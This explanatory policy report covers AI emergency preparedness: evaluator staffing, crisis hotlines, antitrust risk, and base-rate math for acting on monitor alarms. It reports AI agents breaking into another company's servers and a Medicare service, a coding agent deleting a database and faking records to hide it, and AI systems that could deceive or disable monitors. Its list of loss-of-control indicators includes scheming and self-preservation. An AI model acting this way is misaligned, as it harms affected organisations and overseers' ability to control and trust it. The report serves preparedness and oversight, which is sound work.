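People who can test frontier models are scarce, and those held in reserve for an emergency aren't doing testing that might prevent one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the British institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. Thirteen evaluators held in reserve might have found more if they had been doing that testing instead.

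This is a good objection to an idle reserve, even though the reserve could pass a cost-benefit test. In the running example, each percentage point added to the share of emergencies in which a shutdown procedure changes the outcome is worth $5 million a year. An idle reserve costing $5.2 million a year would pay for itself by raising that share from 5% to just over 6%. But the agency would do better to spend the same money on 13 evaluators who do useful routine work and can still be called on in an emergency.

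The objection is much weaker when the work is interruptible, because the agency loses that work only during drills and emergencies. Routine testing also keeps evaluators in practice and produces the baselines they will need. The arrangement would have to raise the share by only a hundredth of a percentage point to justify the drills.

Some slack is also useful in ordinary times. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, requests arrive at random and one team handles them one at a time. If the team is busy 90% of the time, the average wait is nine times the length of an average job. At 75%, it is three times. An agency with several teams would have shorter waits, but they would still grow quickly as it approached full use. At 75%, the agency of 40 would have 10 people free, compared with 4 at 90%.

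### American and British capacity in late 2026

The US government's evaluator is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, in the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes it as tiny. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. At the illustrative cost of $400,000 a person, CAISSI's whole budget would pay for 25 people, leaving nothing for computing. The 600-hour emergency would occupy two thirds of them.

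CAISSI has also been unstable. A new director was hired in April and fired within days, and the replacement resigned a few months later. The head of its parent institute is now acting director. The center has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that this will let politics influence the center's findings, while others think it could bring the center more prominence and money.

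Congress could make the center's future more secure. In June the House science committee advanced a bill to establish it in law and authorize funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if the bill passed, Congress would have to appropriate the money separately.

Britain has more capacity but less power over the companies. The AI Security Institute can't legally compel a developer to share a model. In September the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that restoring access took 17 days, more than five times as long as the entire evaluation in the sizing example.

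The institute may soon have more money and more work. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced that the Budget had added £500 million for cyber defense, testing frontier AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but did not give the institute's share. The prime minister also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and its independent evaluations to AI companies. These are worthwhile uses of its staff, but if the new work fills everyone's time, the institute could grow and still have no more people free in an emergency than it has now.

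### The undisclosed White House framework

In August, the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the White House is asking companies to show the government powerful new models before releasing them. Constantin adds that the government gets 30 days to examine each one. The framework is not classified, but the White House has not published it. The benchmarks are classified, and so are the thresholds that determine which models the framework covers.

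OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the US government's secret AI evaluation framework. Open-source developers were mostly left out, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for documents about the framework, and in September the government released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found very little in them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration then declined to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

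The government could publish its testing procedure, including who receives a model, how quickly, and whom a developer should call, without revealing any test questions. Outside evaluators can't rehearse a procedure they haven't seen, and a small open-source developer may not know that one exists. There is good reason to keep the tests themselves secret, because a published test of hacking or weapons knowledge could help attackers and would let developers train their models to pass.

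Thirty days with each new model would be enough to build good baselines if CAISI or another agency had the staff. But a review before release comes too late for a model that is dangerous during testing, as OpenAI's was in July.

### Verifiers, auditors and evaluators inside labs

California is creating two groups of private evaluators who could add to government capacity. The governor recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence. The governor has told state agencies to speed up work on both laws.

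The safety verifiers would be more useful in an emergency than compliance auditors, who may never have tested whether a model can hack. The state's November recommendations would also require independent testing throughout training and development, so verifiers might already be familiar with an unreleased model when something went wrong with it.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose something similar for Britain, where the national accreditation service would certify testing firms and so create a predictable roster of suppliers. Rosters like these are meant for routine work. To make one useful in an emergency, a government could also record how soon each firm can start, how many of its staff have clearance, what they specialize in, and which developers have paid them.

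Evaluators who already work inside a developer would not have to wait for access. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would place evaluators inside frontier labs and require risk assessments and outside testing. Under the proposal, a lab would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and resident evaluators could collect baselines during that time.

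Resident evaluators at OpenAI might have questioned the June 27 decision to let the test run continue, although they might have been no more worried than the company's own staff. A few residents could not do 600 hours of work in three days. They would mainly help by showing a larger team where to look.

Wasil and colleagues recommended embedded auditors two years before Amodei did, and modeled them on the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. They also wanted a federal AI emergency unit to forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers, with regular drills to test the response.

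Little of this exists yet. California's reporting rules cover part of the detection gap that worried Wasil and colleagues. Britain is planning new incident response for AI security threats (Muncaster 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). But neither Britain nor the United States appears to have permanent government evaluators inside AI companies, and the United States does not appear to have created the emergency unit.

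### Depending on the companies being tested

Evaluators need models, computing power and technical help from the companies they judge, which gives them a reason to soften their criticism if they expect to need these again. The outside investigators in July worked at OpenAI's invitation and used about $400,000 of its credits. They still published a detailed and often unflattering account, so this dependence doesn't always prevent criticism. But OpenAI could have chosen other investigators, and another company could decline to invite any.

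The sums can be much larger. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic would together provide up to £200 million in resources for a new British biosecurity lab. That is well over twice the AI Security Institute's yearly budget, which the Associated Press puts at roughly $80 million. The lab may do excellent work, but its managers would find it hard to publish anything that would make either company withdraw its resources.

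People also move between the two sides. In the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of Parliament's science committee, objected to Matt Clifford's plan to keep chairing ARIA, a public research funder, while taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic. She called this a clear conflict of interest and asked whether some conflicts are too serious to manage by stepping out of particular decisions. ARIA doesn't test models, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the AI Security Institute to work with it on research into verifying AI systems.

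Evaluators inside labs would be the most exposed to company influence. They would work alongside the people they judge, and some would hope for a job there at several times their government salary. Rotating them between companies every year or two would help, as would a waiting period before they could join a company they had inspected. Both rules would make recruiting harder, so the government would probably have to pay evaluators more.

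A government can also make evaluators less dependent on the companies they evaluate. A legal right of access would prevent a company from shutting evaluators out after a critical report. A fee on all frontier developers, based on their size and owed regardless of the findings, could replace credits from the company under investigation. Neither measure would protect evaluators from political pressure, which is the concern about CAISSI's informal reporting to the White House. To guard against that, the law could require evaluators to send their findings to the legislature and the executive at the same time, with dangerous technical details in a classified annex.

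## Setting up crisis channels before a crisis

Evaluators who find a dangerous fault in one company's model may have to warn its competitors and several governments within hours. They can do that only if they already know whom to call and the person who answers believes them. Governments have worked on this problem since 1963, when Washington and Moscow set up their hotline, the best-known crisis channel.

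### The Washington–Moscow hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent President Kennedy a long letter proposing a way to end the crisis. American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode it, and a harsher message arrived before they had replied. The Soviet embassy in Washington depended on a telegraph company's messenger to carry its messages. An article on the legal site Lawfare quotes the ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who recalled praying that the messenger would hurry to the office and "not stop to chat on the way with some girl".

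The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement in June 1963 and opened a direct line between Washington and Moscow that August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because people can misunderstand speech and may answer too quickly. Messages went by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Each side wrote in its own language and encrypted its messages with single-use random tapes, so a message that decrypted into readable text almost certainly came from the other terminal. The governments shared the cable's rent, which was tiny compared with the cost of their missiles.

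Operators tested the Washington–Moscow hotline every hour, the Americans on even hours and the Soviets on odd ones. They sent passages from writers such as Shakespeare and Chekhov, which nobody could mistake for a political signal.

Nearly four years of these tests missed a fault because they covered the line between the two terminals but not the link from the US terminal to the president. When war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbors in June 1967, the Soviet premier sent the first crisis message. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, later recalled that an officer rang to ask what to do with it, because the line ended at the Pentagon and nobody had extended it to the White House. McNamara told the officer to spend a few thousand dollars connecting it.

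American and Soviet leaders exchanged about 20 messages over the hotline during the 1967 Six-Day War. In the most useful one, President Johnson explained that American aircraft had taken off toward the fighting to help a US Navy ship that Israel had attacked by mistake. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war. The two governments used the hotline again when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and in other crises. Nobody can show that it prevented a war, but it let each government explain an action that looked like an attack.

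### Calls that China did not answer

The United States and China also have crisis lines, including one between their defense ministries, but China has often not answered in tense moments. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on a Chinese island, and for hours Chinese officials did not return American officials' calls. In 2022, China suspended several military dialogues over a visit to Taiwan by the speaker of the US House. In February 2023, after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary. The two presidents agreed to restore military communications in November 2023, but progress was slow. "Beijing is unavailable to take your call" (Christian Ruhl, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024) discusses the problem.

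These failures had political causes more than technical ones. Chinese officers often can't speak until the party leadership has settled on a position, and some Chinese strategists think a reliable line would encourage American forces to take more risks near China. Refusing a call is also a way to show anger. A new AI line would have the same weakness unless both governments saw some benefit in answering it.

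### What a working channel needs

Each end needs a named duty officer and a deputy, both able to acknowledge a message without political approval. A reply such as "received, answer within two hours" doesn't commit a government to any position, and Chinese officials could have given one in 2001. The duty officer also needs a tested way to reach whoever can make a decision, which the Pentagon lacked in 1967.

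The person who answers must be able to check who is calling. AI can imitate a voice well enough to fool a colleague, and an AI agent that has broken into a company could send messages from an employee's account. Hanging up and calling back on a number exchanged in person stops most impostors. A code word agreed on paper adds protection and costs nothing.

The channel also needs a fallback that doesn't rely on the affected network. In 2017 the WannaCry attack, which locked computers and demanded a ransom, hit more than a third of the trusts that run English hospitals. Many staff lost their email and had to use their own phones. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, notes that some trusts shut down their systems as a precaution because central advice came too late. AI companies have another reason to keep separate phones and accounts for responders. An agent with administrator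 access might be able to read or alter their discussions, and OpenAI's agents were gaining such access in July 2026.

An agreed message format saves time and reduces misunderstanding. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, countries adopted a treaty specifying what a government should report about a nuclear accident, including when and where it happened and what it released. An AI equivalent could cover which model was involved, what it did, whether any copy was still running, and which network addresses or stolen passwords others should block. It should also have space for what the sender doesn't yet know, because a company that waits until it understands an incident will report it too late. Governments can translate the form and agree on which incidents to report in advance.

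Finally, people need to use the channel for ordinary business. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. American and Russian experience supports this, and shows that a narrow routine that helps both sides can survive a bad relationship. Since 1988 the two countries have run centers that exchange notices required by arms control agreements, such as warnings of missile tests. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would continue the launch notices.

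All of this is cheap. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, which costs $1 million a year at an illustrative $200,000 each. In the running example, the channel would pay for itself if it enabled a shutdown to change the outcome in 5.2% of emergencies instead of 5%. Adding the job to an existing 24-hour operations center would cost less.

### The United States and China

In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) called for such a hotline just after American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI. According to Tsinghua CISS, a security research center in Beijing, the two governments then held no further official AI dialogue for more than two years.

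The US and China resumed talks on AI safety in 2026. President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to the new round in May, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). On September 20, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out American controls on chip exports. That was sensible, because a dispute over chips could easily have sunk it.

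Within a week, the two presidents agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House replaced "AI" with "SI" ("super intelligence"), Trump's preferred name for the technology. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

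Little more was public by mid-November. In a November 10 speech, Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries planned to set up, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that neither government had said who would staff it or what should happen after an alert.

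Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, but the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention the channel. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China–US AI dialogue discuss next?") still said the next round of talks was due that month. NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026) says the presidents are expected to meet at the G20 summit in December, which would give them another opportunity.

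The two countries have agreed to have a channel, but there is no public evidence that anyone is staffing it yet. Its connection to trade policy is another weakness. China's commerce ministry said the September talks on AI took place within the two countries' trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and He are also their countries' lead trade negotiators. If a tariff dispute ended those negotiations, the AI channel might close too. The governments could avoid this by having technical staff run the channel and agreeing to keep it open when other talks stop.

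*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren) proposes a standing dialogue modeled partly on the two countries' talks about military safety at sea. It finds that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. The maritime talks are a good model for establishing regular contact but not for getting an answer in a crisis. They had existed for three years when the calls went unanswered in 2001, and China suspended them, along with other dialogues, in 2022.

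An AI line would be most useful for the kind of message Johnson sent in 1967. Suppose OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese bank in July instead of an American company. Chinese investigators would have traced the attack to American servers and might reasonably have suspected the US government. EconoTimes cites a warning by Christopher LaRoche, also in the Bulletin, that a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack if there are no shared criteria for alerts. A prompt call with the agents' network addresses would have helped the bank block them, even if Beijing didn't believe the explanation.

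### Companies and governments

Most US and European rules on how AI companies talk to governments in an emergency are about filing reports. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, counts three jurisdictions that require incident reports: California, New York and the European Union. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The Future Society adds that no US federal plan governs what happens once a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

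A report can sit unread in an inbox until Monday, so a crisis channel needs a person who answers at night and knows which agencies to alert. Officials must also be able to use it to reach a company faster than the White House reached Anthropic's chief executive in June. Chatham House would extend such channels beyond AI developers to energy, mining and telecommunications companies, which might see the effects of an incident first or have to help contain it.

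Companies have a reason to delay calling, because an early call can become evidence against them. Other companies' lawyers have probably noticed California's lawsuit against OpenAI. Aviation offers a partial solution. Since 1976, NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and others, and the regulator generally doesn't use them to punish the people who report. A similar rule for AI could prevent the call from being used against the company while leaving the company liable for the incident.

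Countries without a frontier developer have a harder problem, because the people they need to reach are abroad. Under Australia's National AI Plan, released in December 2025, the government would handle AI incidents within its existing crisis framework. *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (The Strategist, 2026) argues that officials would then treat them as cyber incidents, which Australia defines as events that affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or systems. That definition doesn't cover a chatbot that coaches someone through making a biological weapon, so officials might put the wrong minister in charge and call the wrong experts.

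The commentators want AI incidents to become a separate category with their own plan. The plan would bring AI developers, data center operators and safety experts into the government's emergency coordination system before a crisis. It would also specify who can authorize steps such as restricting a model or rolling back a service, and set up practical lines of communication with other countries, especially the United States. Australia does not appear to have adopted the proposal.

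Recent events support the part about foreign contacts better than the part about categories. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation. The company found no evidence that the model accessed individual patients' records. Unauthorized entry fits the existing definition of a cyber incident quite well, so Australia's cyber plan could have covered it. But the people who could stop the model worked for a company in California, and Australian officials would have needed to know whom to call there.

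### Competitors and antitrust law

Rival AI companies often need to warn one another, since a flaw in one model may be in the others too. They can already do this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In 2025, the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. An agreement among large developers doesn't necessarily help a smaller company if their agents attack it, as Hugging Face's experience shows.

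American antitrust law makes companies cautious about going further. It forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements to fix prices or limit output. A pact among several AI companies to stop training for a month can look like an agreement to limit output, even if their motive is safety.

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said safety work did not have to wait for one.

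An allegation is not proof, and this one concerns public statements about the pace of development, not emergency warnings. But even a weak antitrust case is expensive to defend, and successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. If a company's lawyers think public remarks can lead to a lawsuit, they will worry more about private calls between rivals.

Altman is probably right about simple warnings. Telling a competitor which stolen passwords to cancel does not restrict anyone's output, and in 2014 the US antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise concerns. Amodei's request matters more for what companies might do after a warning. Chatham House wants companies to synchronize their responses with counterparts, including shutting down models when a danger crosses an agreed line, and a plaintiff would attack that kind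 of coordination.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. They have good reason to be wary, because companies could use a broad exemption to discuss release dates and prices, or to keep out new competitors. But guidance binds only the agencies that issue it, so a letter from a regulator would not have stopped the private subscribers who brought the September lawsuit.

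Congress could give companies more certainty about antitrust law without a broad exemption. A 2015 law protected companies from antitrust claims when they shared technical details of cyber threats, but not when they fixed prices or divided up markets. It lapsed for about six weeks in late 2025 because of a sunset clause. A similar law for AI incidents could protect companies for a few days at a time while they share facts about a danger and the steps needed to contain it. Until one exists, companies can reduce their antitrust risk by sharing only that information, deciding separately whether to pause, and keeping a record of every call. If several companies need to stop at once, a government order would be legally safer than an agreement among them.

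### Agreements drafted in advance

People using a crisis channel may need to agree on what to do as well as share information. Chatham House argues that crises mostly speed up the use of existing institutions and rarely create new ones. In the 2008 financial crisis, central banks and finance ministries could act together quickly because they already had legal powers and knew one another. During Covid-19, the World Health Organization could not enforce its advice, and countries mostly improvised separately.

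The hotline and the Chernobyl treaty both came after a disaster or near-disaster, too late to help with the crisis that prompted them. Diplomats finished the Chernobyl treaty in about five months, but they had a head start because the International Atomic Energy Agency had issued voluntary guidelines on reporting such accidents a year earlier.

Chatham House recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements that governments draft now and sign when a crisis makes them politically possible. Governments would settle the scope, main obligations and technical language in advance. They would write the text in modules so they could use the parts that fit the crisis, and they would rely on bodies that already have experience enforcing rules. International organizations could prepare their own procedures without waiting for a treaty. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators,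 could extend its crisis arrangements to cover a financial shock caused by AI.

Chatham House's main precedent for drafting an agreement in advance is a 2016 deal to phase down HFCs, a group of gases that warm the climate. American officials had a full draft years before other countries would accept it. This shows that a draft can survive a long wait, but phasing down a gas takes decades, so it is weak evidence that governments could adopt a prepared draft in a few days. For the first hours of an emergency, Chatham House relies more on back-channels between decision-makers, and considers large international forums too slow. It would also create rapid-response teams of technical experts from allied countries, probably through the existing network of AI safety institutes.

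AI companies also expect a crisis to change what is politically possible. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises but said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

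According to Curi, this planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a crisis. Contacts in Congress would be little help to an engineer who needed to warn a power company at 3 a.m. The planning also shows a risk in Chatham House's approach. In a crisis, legislators will take whichever draft is ready, and the companies have more money and staff to write drafts than almost anyone else. Governments and independent groups should therefore publish their own drafts while there is still time to criticize them.

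### Deception, secrets and delay

Governments can use crisis channels to lie. Before the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet intelligence officer who regularly passed private messages to the Kennedys assured them that the weapons going to Cuba were defensive. But private talks helped end the crisis, when Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador and offered to remove American missiles from Turkey. Closing a channel gives little protection, because a government can also lie in public. It is safer to act first on the parts of a message that technicians can check. For example, they can confirm whether an attack is coming from a particular network address even if they distrust the government that supplied the address.

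A false warning could still lead a rival to shut down valuable systems needlessly, which is one more argument against automating large shutdowns.

A warning can also reveal secrets. If a government describes exactly how a model escaped, the recipient learns about the model's abilities and perhaps how to exploit the same flaw. The alert should therefore include what others need to block or look for, but not how the model escaped. Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes. But former officials told Chow that talks also give Washington useful insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China presumably hopes to learn about American AI too, so both sides have a reason to keep talking.

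Critics worry that the talks will fail or overreach. ChinaTalk's *how trump and xi can do ai safety*, by a veteran American diplomat who favors talks, recalls that earlier efforts turned into airings of grievances or collapsed over unrelated disputes. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* supports crisis channels but warns that the discussions could drift toward enforceable limits on American AI companies. A line used only for incident alerts would largely avoid both problems, because its staff would have no authority to negotiate.

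The more serious danger is that leaders announce a channel and treat the problem as solved. In October 2016 the Obama administration used a US–Russian channel for cyber incidents to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election, but the warning could not compel Russia to stop. An AI alert could not compel anyone to act either. If Beijing called about an American model attacking Chinese hospitals, the US official who answered would still need a company that could stop the model, and the legal authority to force the company to act if it refused.

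## Deciding when to act on a warning

A call over a crisis channel or an alert from a monitor is only evidence of an emergency, and somebody has to decide whether that evidence is strong enough to act on. Most warnings of rare events are false, even from a good alarm. A single warning is therefore a poor reason for a drastic step, but it can justify one that takes little effort and causes little disruption.

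### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an emergency has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening in any month, close to the 0.1% a year in the running example, and that an alarm sounds in 90% of emergencies and falsely in 1% of months. In a million months there would be about 100 emergencies, and the alarm would sound for 90 of them. It would also sound in about 10,000 months when nothing was wrong, so only 90 of roughly 10,090 alarms, or 0.9%, would be real.

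Many people would guess 90%, because they confuse how often the alarm sounds in an emergency with how often there is an emergency when it sounds. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson) showed that this mistake, the base-rate fallacy, also matters for software that detects hackers. On reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate limits how useful such software can be, and the rate it needs may be too low to achieve.

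A second independent alarm raises the probability of an emergency from about 0.9% to about 45%. The alarm is 90 times as likely to sound in a month with an emergency as in a month without one (90% against 1%), so each independent alarm multiplies the odds of an emergency by 90. The odds start at 1 to 9,999, rise to 90 to 9,999 after one alarm, and reach 8,100 to 9,999 after a second.

Detectors for AI agents have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested software that looks for agents an attacker has taken over. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it rated a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless run about 88% of the time. But when only 2% of runs were attacks, it raised 12 false alerts for every true one. If only 0.1% were attacks, one alert in 250 would be true. The detector also flagged 39% of the harmless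 runs that were hard to tell from attacks, compared with 12% of ordinary ones, so a test that used only ordinary runs would have overstated its performance.

The illustrative alarm sounds falsely in about 1% of months, or once in eight years, which is far less often than any single monitor is likely to achieve. If a monitor checked a million runs a month and wrongly flagged 1% of them, staff would get 10,000 false alerts a month. To match the alarm's rate, it could wrongly flag only about one run in 100 million. People and other software therefore need to sort through the raw alerts to produce a usable alarm. *Intrusion Detection*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, warns that people may disable or ignore a system that raises frequent false alarms.

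### A threshold for acting

Acting is worthwhile if its average benefit is greater than its cost. The average benefit is the chance that the emergency is real, multiplied by what acting would save if it is. Rearranging this gives a rule:

act if the chance of a real emergency > cost of acting ÷ average saving in a real emergency

In the running example, a full shutdown costs $2 billion and saves $25 billion on average in a real emergency, so the threshold is 8%. Suppose the company could also take a partial step, such as cutting its agents off from the internet while customers keep using its chatbot. If this costs $50 million and is half as effective, it saves $12.5 billion on average, so its threshold is 0.4%.

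One alarm raises the chance of a real emergency to 0.9%, which justifies the partial step but not a full shutdown. On average, the partial step would then be worth about $60 million after costs, while a shutdown would lose about $1.8 billion. Two alarms raise the chance to 45%, which makes a shutdown worth about $9 billion.

The 8% threshold applies when the only alternative to a shutdown is doing nothing. If the partial step is also available, a shutdown costs $1.95 billion more than that step and saves $12.5 billion more if the emergency is real, so the company should prefer the shutdown only when the probability of an emergency is above about 16%. Two alarms still put the probability above that level.

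A company that shut everything down after any single alarm would do so falsely about 12 times a century. That would cost $240 million a year on average, nearly ten times the $25 million the procedure is worth. If the company waited for two alarms, it would shut down falsely only about once in 800 years, but both alarms would sound in only 81% of real emergencies. The partial step gives some protection in the other cases and allows time to look for a second sign.

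Other preparations change the threshold. If customers have fallbacks that halve the cost of a shutdown, the threshold falls from 8% to 4%, and the company can act on weaker evidence. If nobody has tested the procedure and its readiness is only 25%, the threshold rises to 16%.

The 90% catch rate is also optimistic. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) found that a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless cases caught 39% of misaligned behavior on average, and the best combination of methods caught 45%. If two independent alarms each caught 45% of emergencies, hearing both would still raise the chance of an emergency to about 17%, just enough to justify a shutdown. But both would sound in only a fifth of real emergencies, so weak alarms do most of their harm by missing emergencies.

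### When the alarms are not independent

Multiplying the odds by 90 twice is correct only if a false alarm from one monitor doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely. Two monitors that use the same AI model and read the same logs will often both raise false alarms over the same odd but harmless run. If the second monitor also sounds in half of the months when the first sounds falsely, two alarms raise the chance of an emergency to only 1.6%. A company that multiplied by 90 twice would put the chance at 45% and shut down without good reason. Two alarms justify going beyond the partial step only if the second monitor sounds in at most about 4% of the months when the first sounds falsely.

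Dependence between the monitors also makes it less reassuring when the second one raises no alarm. If the monitors are independent, the lack of a second alarm lowers the chance of an emergency from 0.9% to about 0.09%, and the company can lift the partial step. But an AI system that can disable or deceive one monitor may be able to do the same to the other, in which case the lack of a second alarm is only weak evidence that there is no emergency.

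A good second alarm is a different kind of evidence, such as unusual network traffic after a warning from a chain-of-thought monitor. A report from outside the company is better still. Hugging Face's discovery of the July attack could have been such a report if the two companies had shared a crisis channel. People should still check where outside reports come from, because two agencies repeating the same rumor provide only one piece of evidence.

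### Warning levels

Nobody can calculate these probabilities precisely during an emergency, so real plans use simpler triggers. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, adapted a method that US intelligence developed during the Cold War to watch for missile launches and military buildups. They distinguish an indicator, which is a behavior to look for, from an indication, which is a documented case of it. They propose seven indicators:

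- scheming, or covertly pursuing other goals while appearing to cooperate;
- manipulation of vulnerable users or human operators;
- deception;
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown or correction;
- unauthorized acquisition of resources, such as network access;
- goal misgeneralization, or competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation;
- drift, or a gradual loss of good behavior after release.

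The indicators feed into six warning levels, which have the same colors as the US government's scale for cyberattacks. Matthews describes that scale in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*.

| Level | Loss of control (proposed) | US cyber severity scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0, white | No indications anywhere | Unconfirmed or insignificant incident |
| 1, green | Indications only in research or controlled tests | Wider consequences unlikely |
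| 2, yellow | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that agree | Wider consequences possible |
| 3, orange | Consistent patterns across deployments, or two indicators together | Measurable impact expected on security, safety or the economy |
| 4, red | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, concealment, measurable harm | Severe, with significant consequences expected |
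| 5, black | Controls fundamentally compromised and harm at scale | Imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or lives |

The loss-of-control levels depend largely on what AI systems do, so the level can rise before anyone gets hurt. But the levels are hard to apply. The July agents were taking a test, which suggests Level 1, but they also broke into another company's servers and did measurable harm, which suggests Level 4. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explains that the move from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. OpenAI could reverse it, which suggests Level 3 at most.

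Small incidents can also look like severe ones. The coding agent that wiped a company's database in 2025 also invented records to hide the loss. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues link this behavior to three indicators, and it did real harm, so it meets several of the criteria for Level 4. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the event as isolated and quickly contained, and Stix and colleagues class it as only a Deviation.

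Someone has to filter the reports before counting them. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which searches online posts for incidents, gives rules for excluding common false positives, such as models that get facts wrong, models that refuse harmful requests as intended, and users who role-play with a chatbot about breaking free.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't say which level applies now or assign a specific response to each one. They warn that AI systems may act faster than people can respond, and that a system could already be widely used by the time it reaches Level 4. The levels are therefore more useful for briefing officials than for triggering a shutdown.

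The cyber scale is part of a response plan that assigns responsibilities. Under a draft update, the FBI would lead efforts to investigate and counter the threat, the cybersecurity agency CISA would help victims, and a special group would coordinate federal operations. The scale's weakness for AI is that it rates any unconfirmed incident zero. In the running example, an alarm with a 99% chance of being false can still justify a partial step.

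### If-then commitments

AI companies link triggers to actions more directly through if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to add stated safeguards or hold a model back if it reaches a certain capability. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha cites Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. Mengesha credits these policies with clear triggers, named decision-makers and firm promises not to deploy a model without the required safeguards.

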